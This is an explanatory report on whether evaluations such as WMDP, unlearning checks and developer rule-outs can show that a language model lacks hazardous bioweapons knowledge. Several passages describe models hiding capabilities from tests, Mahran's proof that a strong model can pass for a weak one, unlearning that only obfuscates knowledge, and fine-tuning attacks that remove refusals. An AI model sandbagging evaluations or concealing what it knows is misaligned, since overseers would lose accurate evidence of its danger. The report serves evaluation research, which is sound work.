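# Whether model evaluations can certify the absence of hazardous factual knowledge

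## What hazardous knowledge is and how tests look for it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, some of which deals with pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons. Hazardous factual knowledge is the facts a model learns that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological or chemical agents. Developers sometimes state that a model lacks this knowledge, and a regulator, auditor or customer then has to decide whether to believe them. If a developer supports the statement with evidence and invites others to rely on it, the statement amounts to a certificate of absence.

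The question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block answers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer cannot take back a published model, and users can retrain it until it stops refusing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, concludes that refusals are not a lasting safeguard for such a release and raises the possibility of withholding dangerous biology facts during training instead. Two research groups have built models that could at least plausibly be said to lack hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology from the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest, a method known as data filtering.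 In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used unlearning, which means further training a finished model to remove hazardous knowledge.

The best general models of late 2026 are rarely candidates for certification that they lack hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored about 87 percent on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues published with their unlearning method. Human experts have a baseline of 60 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. In 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests behind that decision and largely agreed with it.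 Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that by August 2026 many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risk.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Amazon (2026) reported that its open-weight model Ergo, released on December 1, completed 65 percent of a held-out set of the company's own software tasks, compared with 55 percent for OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.5 and 85 percent for Anthropic's current Claude Opus 5.5. Coding scores do not measure biology knowledge, but they give an idea of how small the gap has become between models that anyone can alter and models that companies keep under their control.

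### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model does not say it" is a claim about behaviour in ordinary use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can measure refusals directly. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one such test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran on 52 models from 10 developers. It includes 149 prompts about research knowledge that a model should withhold from the general public, and 144 harmless biology prompts that it should always answer. A model could get a perfect score and still contain every fact in question. When SecureBio examined pre-release models from OpenAI, they regularly steered dual-use queries towards safer responses, but SecureBio did not systematically assess whether a determined user could get around this.

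"The model cannot be brought to say it" is a much larger claim, because it covers every effort that anyone might make. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show everything it knows, and testers can only ever try some of the available methods. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack on one of their unlearned models for 2,500 steps, over seven hours of computing, and got gibberish. The same attack had overcome the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. Other researchers later succeeded against the same unlearning method with prompts that they wrote by hand, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

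"The model never learned it" (or, for an unlearned model, "no longer holds it") is a claim about what is inside the model, whatever anyone asks. Deeb and Roger give it an exact meaning with a harmless example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that the true year had been 1949 and that the training text had reflected this. If unlearning has really removed the fact, the model that comes out should be no different in the two cases, apart from the random variation in any training run. In symbols, Y is the answer to the question, θ stands for the trained model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and U is the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

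I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger do not compute the quantity directly. They estimate it from the accuracy of a model's answers after an attempt to bring the facts back.

If a fact is absent in this sense, no prompt can draw it out. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the filtering study by the research group that led it, points out that even a model stripped of all its refusals is unlikely to help if it lacks the relevant knowledge entirely. But failing to draw out a fact does not show that it is absent, since a model can store a fact without stating it. Absence also applies only to closed-book answers, which rely on stored knowledge alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models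 could still use dangerous information when a supplied text contained it.

### How facts get into a model, and how developers try to keep them out

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights this way on 550 billion tokens. If enough of the text mentions that the World Health Organization began in 1948, the model comes to assign "1948" a high probability wherever a sentence calls for that year. The fact is stored as many small adjustments to weights that also serve other purposes, so an inspector can't look it up as a separate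 entry.

When someone asks a model a question, the text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers called an internal state. The last layer converts its list into token probabilities, which software uses to pick the words of the answer. A model can therefore store a fact in its weights without giving it in the answer, so researchers distinguish encoding (the model stores the fact) from recall (the model produces it when asked).

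Data filtering removes hazardous text before training. In a basic version that Anthropic describes, a classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer discards those above a threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues used two stages to save computation. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology, then checked each training document for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents in the main training set contained too few of them to need further review. In the lighter of their two filters, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones, while the stricter filter dropped every flagged document. The classifier increased the computation needed for training by less than 1 percent. Filtering cannot help with a model that has already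 been trained, and outsiders must rely on the developer's account of it. EleutherAI noted that, as of 2025, some developers reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods, how much text they removed or precisely how it affected what the model could do.

Unlearning starts from the finished model. The method of Li and colleagues, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), adjusts the weights to reduce a sum of two penalties:

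L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget applies to text on dangerous subjects. At one chosen layer, it measures the squared distance between the model's internal states and a scaled-up, fixed random direction. Reducing it scrambles those states, so later layers can make little use of them. L_retain applies to ordinary text and measures how far the internal states have drifted from the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, because RMU changes only three layers, it may obfuscate knowledge more than remove it. In that case, the model would not meet the definition that Deeb and Roger later gave.

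### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about a model's knowledge can come from its answers, token probabilities, internal states, response to further training, or training data. All but the first generally require more access than an outsider has by default.

| Evidence | Access a tester needs | What it can show | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Permission to send prompts | Facts the model produces when asked | Facts behind refusals, deliberate errors or an unsuitable question format |
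| Token probabilities | An interface that reveals them, or the weights | A leaning towards the right answer even where the written reply would be a refusal | Facts that do not reach the output at all |
| Internal states | The weights | Facts present during processing but missing from the output | Facts in the weights that the question does not activate |
| Further training | The weights, or a service for retraining the model | Facts that come back although nobody retaught them | Facts that the retraining fails to revive |
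| Training data | The developer's records | Whether the model ever met the relevant documents | Documents that a filter missed, and facts that a model can infer from the rest |

A model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but they depend heavily on how the tester asks. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, using a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Those researchers measured the model's familiarity with the books by how it continued Harry Potter passages, and found it 77 percent lower than before. But the model did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions.

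Testers can score a model from its token probabilities, without having it write an answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions, in which software takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. This produces a score even for a model that would have refused to answer in conversation. O'Brien and colleagues also used a stricter format that left the options out of the prompt and measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each candidate answer, corrected for length. In this format, the model cannot compare the options and eliminate the implausible ones.

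Researchers read internal states with a probe, a small model trained to predict the right answer from those states. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of their test questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing on unlearned models, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the knowledge was not merely masked. Deeb and Roger object that a simple probe cannot detect information that stays in the weights without showing up in the states.

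Further training can test whether knowledge remains in a model's weights. Deeb and Roger's retraining test starts with a set of facts that the developer meant to remove, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. The tester retrains the model on most of the facts and then asks about the rest. If the model answers correctly, the remaining facts must already have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't include them. But if two questions draw on the same information, retraining on one may teach the model the answer to the other.

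Training data is the only evidence that does not depend on getting the model to reveal anything, but using it requires knowing which documents contain which facts. *SHRED* (2026) looked for distinctive words from WMDP's correct answers in the text collections that researchers use to make models unlearn the test's subjects. It found at least one such word for 92.9 percent of the biology questions and 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions, but many of the matches were coincidental. A model evidently learns much of this material from other sources, so a developer cannot tell which facts it lacks from a list of the documents removed. Thinking Machines adds that a capable model may be able to work out some of the filtered material by general reasoning.

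### The WMDP benchmark

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues released it in 2024 after spending more than $200,000 developing it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI led the consortium, which had members at SecureBio and many universities. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The final version has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's original announcement, gives 4,157, the count in the first release.

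WMDP uses proxy questions, on material that leads up to dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one component of it. No question is supposed to ask for a truly dangerous fact, since a public test of such facts would spread them. The writers dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls.

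Li and colleagues checked whether results on the proxy questions carry over to more hazardous ones. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they gave these to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only two measurements on one small model with one unlearning method.

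A model that knows nothing and picks at random among four options will get about 25 percent right, which is the chance level. On 1,273 questions the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so pure guessing will nearly always score between 22 and 28 percent. Unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent, although its score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell by half. Li and colleagues describe the biology result as near random, but 31.2 percent is more than luck would explain. Either some knowledge survived or the model was using clues in the wording. The second explanation is quite possible, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent.

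Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Ho and Berg likewise find poor results on biology benchmarks reassuring and good results ambiguous. On this view, a low WMDP score is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous, provided that the low score reflects missing knowledge.

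Unlearning researchers in 2026 mostly take that for granted. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) treats WMDP as the standard test of hazardous knowledge and interprets lower accuracy as stronger forgetting. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses it to test Zephyr-7B, with MMLU to check whether the model keeps the knowledge it should. WMDP is less useful for frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists its biology and chemistry sections among one leading developer's safety tests, but Ho and Berg had already judged WMDP largely saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

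### What a certificate would have to state

Anyone certifying that a model lacks hazardous knowledge would first have to specify which facts the certificate covers, which is difficult because "dangerous biology" has no clear boundary. A score on proxy questions measures only knowledge of the proxy material. Extending the result to the dangerous facts themselves requires separate evidence that models that know one tend to know the other. The 122 private questions provide such evidence on a small scale.

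It would also have to identify the exact model. Developers often test several versions before release, and the Future of Life Institute thought it worth recording that one company ran its final tests on the same version that it published. For an open-weight model, the statement would have to specify whether it covers the model after users have retrained it or connected it to a search engine.

A finding that a model did not reveal a fact also means little unless the reader knows whether the testers had the weights or could only send prompts, and how hard they tried to elicit it. Thinking Machines reports that it trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests before testing them, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Many published accounts give less detail. Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests for help with such weapons but, according to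 the Future of Life Institute, disclosed neither their method nor their scope. Ho and Berg complain that developers often leave out what elicitation they used and whether it was sufficient, details that seem unlikely to be dangerous to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM reporting framework to see what they include and omit.

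The chance of error is the hardest item to estimate. A margin of 1.2 percentage points on a test score accounts only for lucky and unlucky guesses. A model can also hold the facts despite a clean result, because the questions missed them, the format suppressed them or the model withheld them. The reader of a certificate needs to know how likely that is. To estimate it, testers need to try a method on models already known to hold or lack the facts and count how often it is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues have released sets of models that come close to meeting this need, with the same architecture but trained with and without the filtered documents.

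## The view that thorough testing can rule it out

Developers usually publish a rule-out, a judgement from test results that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Most do not certify that a model lacks a body of knowledge. The reasoning behind a rule-out is that a dangerous model would almost certainly do well on a good test, so a model that does badly, after a serious effort to get the best out of it, is probably not dangerous.

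SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes much the same case. If a properly elicited model performs badly and clearly lacks certain knowledge, SecureBio becomes more confident that it poses no corresponding real-world risk. The claim is limited to the corresponding risk because poor results in virology are no evidence about chemical weapons.

SecureBio ranks the evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers. The lowest is theoretical arguments, which draw on past attempts to make such weapons, expert interviews and forecasts. These arguments were enough to start research, but they seldom convince a sceptic. The second tier is tests of models, from multiple-choice exams to long tasks in a simulated research environment. The third is uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The highest is an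 actual attack or near miss involving AI. Even that might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have managed without the model.

Much of the argument for relying on tests is practical. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A large enough uplift study costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year. Anthropic alone released three major models between September 1 and November 9, 2026. SecureBio argues that people who dismiss tests altogether are demanding a quality of evidence that the field cannot afford at this pace of releases.

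### How a low score can mislead

SecureBio lists seven weaknesses of tests, and they affect rule-outs differently. If the answers have leaked into the training data, a model's score will be too high, so a low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Weak elicitation makes scores too low, because testers who give a model no search tool, prompt it clumsily or skip extra training in the subject will record less than a determined user could get. SecureBio therefore treats scores as typically lower bounds (the model can do at least this much), and critics of rule-outs base their main objection on this. A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, a problem that SecureBio considers unsolved. Developers may also have reasons to keep a score down once regulation or company policy depends on it. SecureBio finds it easy to imagine a firm suppressing a model's results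 on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability keeps growing.

For these reasons, SecureBio says that rule-outs are only as good as the elicitation behind them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous before testing, and that harmless models always score low. If a dangerous model would score low only one time in 20, a low score reduces the probability of danger to about 5 percent. If elicitation is so weak that a dangerous model would score low half the time, a low score reduces it only to about 33 percent.

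How low the probability has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than raising a false alarm. If it were 100 times as bad, a developer should add safeguards unless the probability of danger were below about 1 percent. In the example above, even the well-elicited test would not justify omitting them.

### An inability safety case

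A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have long had to write them. An inability safety case argues that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even with no safeguards at all. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a version for cyberattacks. They start from ways in which harm could happen, choose tasks that stand in for them, and then connect the test conditions and results to the claim that the risk is low. Applied to hazardous knowledge, the argument has five steps:

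1. The developer specifies the dangerous task and who might attempt it.
2. Experts identify the knowledge that the task requires. Only indispensable knowledge counts, because a model's ignorance is no obstacle to an attacker who already knows the fact, can look it up or can take another route.
3. Testers measure whether the model has that knowledge, usually with proxy questions and tasks.
4. They elicit it as strongly as they can. They remove the model's refusals, give it tools and time to reason, and retrain it if an attacker could do the same.
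5. They check that the best result falls below the danger threshold by a margin wide enough to cover measurement error and later improvements in elicitation.

If every step holds, the conclusion follows, since a model that lacks something indispensable cannot supply it. As with WMDP scores, though, a good result does not show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats two automated tests this way. In both, models predict the properties of biological sequences from unpublished data, and in one they also design new sequences. Anthropic calls the results an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient".

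It is difficult to link test results to the real threat. NTI (2026), a security non-profit, runs a working group for organisations that test models' biological capabilities in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It notes that, depending on their design, such tests may support conclusions about a model's capability, its safeguards or the uplift it gives people, but none directly measures biological risk. Differences in method can also make findings about the same model look inconsistent.

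### Anthropic's rule-outs

Rising test scores led Anthropic to apply its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The concern, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), was that the model could help people with a basic scientific background cause biological harm. Within a year, Claude models had gone from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it on a virology troubleshooting test, even though the experts had answered questions in their own specialities. Anthropic concluded that it no longer had good enough evidence to rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it did not conclude that the model was dangerous.

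The judgement on Opus 4 was about its overall capability, although knowledge tests contributed to it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reports ten kinds of test, including questions on bioweapons knowledge, expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model) and trials with human participants. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

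Other developers ran into the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts and backed by about 30 governments, notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* names four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, that say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they have responded with safeguards. Their case for safety therefore no longer depends on the models lacking these capabilities, at least for known weapons.

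Anthropic kept using rule-outs for more serious abilities. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, has a section headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations", which concern the next safety level up. In February 2026 the company adopted a new policy, which puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

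Two thresholds remain for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of these weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, so it protects its strongest models as if they have. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model from June 2026, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

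For the strongest models, only CB-2 is left to rule out, and doing so has become harder. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than its decisions on earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The September 1 report on Mythos 5.1 shows that such a judgement now depends little on missing knowledge. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts. On both long virology tasks, it exceeded 0.80, the score Anthropic considers notable. On the sequence-design test, it matched the top performers among 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market.

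Anthropic ruled out CB-2 mainly because of what experts found when they worked with Mythos 5.1. They rated its help from 0 to 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model the top rating, which is for insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, and it built on weak plans instead of challenging them. It sometimes misreported the findings of published papers, and some of its figures were guesses. Anthropic considered these weaknesses disqualifying for CB-2. Better prompts and tools reduced them somewhat, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort.

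For elicitation, the experts generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in this version than in the released one, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence. If so, using the helpful-only version may have made a false rule-out slightly more likely, although it was meant to prevent one.

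*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to cross the CB-2 threshold. But the reviewers object that the decision relied heavily on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. They also suspect that elicitation was weak in the sequence-design test, where the model could use one million tokens, costing about $50, while people could spend up to three hours. They estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its conclusions on chemical and biological risk, although outsiders had tested the model for other risks.

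Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict of CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Comparing the two is a reasonable way to assess a similar model, but any mistake in judging Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards that allow general release. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams tackled research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working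 days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released less than seven weeks earlier. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours allowed without the model. However, no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the same "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" as in earlier models.

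Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports as they come out, agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 and thinks it unlikely that such a small improvement crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz is more worried about a later model, expecting that someone will eventually find a way to overcome the weaknesses that now limit these models, and is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch that change in advance. Mowshowitz also asks what higher result would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, an outsider cannot tell how wide the safety margin is.

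The CB-2 decisions concern overall capability. They are not evidence that Claude lacks hazardous factual knowledge, because Anthropic treats the same models as able to help people make known weapons.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to anticipate how users might retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could and then measure the result, an approach they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model further on relevant tasks and gave it a web browser. They did similar work on cybersecurity.

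The researchers then found that their altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below the "High" level in its risk policy. For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss increased the biological capability available to the public at most slightly. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

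This is a much stronger basis for a rule-out than a test of the model as released. OpenAI had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match, and it used them to raise the score. But the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below "High". The comparison with other open-weight models supports only the conclusion that one more release would add little to the danger, which could be true even if all the models were dangerous. Attackers can also apply better training methods to the published weights years later, so the result holds only as long as OpenAI's effort remains close to the best anyone can do.

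OpenAI's conclusion, like Anthropic's, was about capability. The altered model had a web browser, so its score reflects what it could find and use as well as what it had stored. The score is useful to a developer who wants to know what an attacker could achieve with the model, but an auditor cannot use it to determine which facts the weights contain.

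## The view that testing can never prove absence

Critics of rule-outs argue that a correct answer to a question too hard to guess shows that a model holds the fact, but a wrong answer does not show that the model lacks it, because the question may have failed to elicit it. On this view, getting more wrong answers to more questions does not settle whether the model lacks the fact.

Dijkstra (1970) raised this objection about computer programs in *Notes on Structured Programming*, arguing that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. One example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could check only a negligible fraction and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to reason from the mechanism's internal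 structure instead of treating it as a black box. That works for a program written to be understood, but a language model's weights come out of training, so there is no written design to reason from.

### Lower bounds on what a model can do

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the objection to AI in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a test result gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether the model could do better. A model that fails a test may pass it with more training, better tools or a new way of prompting.

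Their main example comes from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in one benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

Better tools cannot add a fact to a model's weights, so this problem affects closed-book knowledge tests less. But changing the question format can have a similar effect, as it did with the model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. Barnett and Thiergart also worry that a model could pick up the missing parts of a skill from text in its prompt. A certificate of absence covers only stored knowledge, so this would not make it false, but it is a reason not to treat the certificate as a promise of safety.

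Barnett and Thiergart still see several uses for tests, including, in principle, assessing whether people could misuse an existing model, because only the abilities that people manage to elicit matter for misuse. If testers who are better than any likely attacker cannot get dangerous help from a model, attackers probably cannot either. Testers can gain that advantage by using versions without safety training, or by retraining the model when attackers cannot. They can probably outdo amateurs, but it is harder to judge whether they can outdo a state, because information about what states can do is classified. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing tests missed important threats or elicited too little.

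The testers' advantage over attackers largely disappears once a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. The exception is therefore least useful for open-weight models, for which a certificate of absence would matter most.

Tests also help researchers understand how abilities develop, give society early warning of what AI may do, and provide governments with shared evidence for decisions. Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving outside auditors the same access as developers and setting limits well below the point of danger, to allow for abilities that testers miss. They object to making tests the main way of ensuring safety. SecureBio's reply that the field cannot produce better evidence at the current pace of releases is a practical point and does not refute the argument that testing cannot prove absence.

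Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the lower-bound claim a commonplace and proves a version of it that does not depend on how hard testers try. A model that can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can tell apart can answer as a less discerning model would, without revealing that it is doing so. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both in the same way, and an evaluator who sees the difference will notice if they call for different answers. A strong model can therefore pass for a weak one, but not the reverse. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating.

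The proof shows that a suitable way of behaving exists, but Mahran's theory does not cover whether any particular model could work it out. Assuming cooperation may be reasonable for a small model that shows no sign of noticing tests, but much less so for a frontier model.

### What a sample of questions can show

Sampling does give testers something short of proof. Suppose that a subject consists of 10,000 facts. A tester picks 300 of them at random and asks about each without offering answer options, and the model gets every one wrong. If the model knew a share p of the facts, the probability of this result would be about

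(1 − p)^300.

If a model knows about 1 percent of a subject, it has about a 5 percent chance of answering none of 300 randomly chosen questions correctly. A tester who sees no correct answers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model knows no more than about 1 percent of the subject. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the seminal discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

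One percent of 10,000 is still 100 facts, and the result doesn't show which ones they might be. To be equally confident that the model knows none of the facts, the tester would have to ask about 9,500 of them, since a single known fact would have a 5 percent chance of being among the 500 left untested. For a hazardous subject, that would mean writing nearly all of the dangerous knowledge into the test.

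Multiple-choice questions give a looser limit because some right answers are lucky guesses. A model that scored exactly at chance on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions could still know up to about 2.7 percent of the answers, at the same confidence level. The 300 open-ended questions give a tighter limit with less than a quarter as many questions.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts testers trying to provoke harmful answers need for at most a 5 percent chance of seeing none. They need 299 prompts if 1 percent of answers are harmful, 2,995 if 0.1 percent are, and 29,956 if 0.01 percent are. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

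Kaur defends tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A clean result sets an upper limit on the rate of harm, which developers could report without collecting new data. When harm would be fairly common, finding none is strong evidence. For example, in judging whether a model's rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as informative as a single harmful answer. But to certify absence is to claim that the model cannot produce the harmful output at all. Kaur finds that a clean result is almost no evidence of this, however many prompts the tester uses, because a model that produces the output only rarely would also nearly always come out clean.

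### Why the 1 percent limit does not hold here

The calculation assumes that the tester draws questions at random from a defined body of facts, but nobody has a complete list of dangerous biology facts. Test writers instead cover the topics that occur to them. WMDP's writers also deliberately left out sensitive questions, so the published test could not include the facts that a certificate is about. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the results from another, unless there is reason to think the two are related. Li and colleagues' test of Zephyr-7B on 122 private questions provides weak evidence of such a relationship.

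Questions also tend to overlap. A model that misses one question about a topic will often miss the next, so the second wrong answer adds less information. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of related questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 questions are worth about 158 independent ones, and the 1 percent limit becomes roughly 1.9 percent. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation.

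The calculation also assumes that a model that knows a fact will always show it. If the model shows only half of the facts it knows, the limit doubles to 2 percent. If the tester has no idea what proportion it shows, they cannot state a limit. The proportion can be very low for some facts. Researchers have found facts that a model held internally but did not produce once in 1,000 sampled answers. Kaur proposes measuring the proportion on a model already known to have the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the result.

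### An experiment with invented facts

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, ran a check of this sort on unlearning, using invented facts so that they would know exactly what each model had learned. They ran the experiment on nine small open models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, using five random seeds for each model. They call each of the 45 combinations of model and seed a "cell".

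In each cell they taught a model eight invented facts, four to remove later and four to keep. The facts to keep made the task realistic, since otherwise an unlearning method could succeed by restoring the original model. They trained another copy of the model the same way but without the four facts to be removed, to show how a model behaves when it has never learned them. They then applied several unlearning methods at various settings to the model that had learned all eight facts, which produced 820 candidates across the 45 cells.

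Yang and Yeung measure a model's knowledge of a fact by the probability p that it assigns to the right answer. They convert p into a loss of −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of one half is a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1 in 100 is a loss of 4.6 nats. A model that knows a fact has a low loss on it, and each one-nat drop means the right answer is about 2.7 times as probable.

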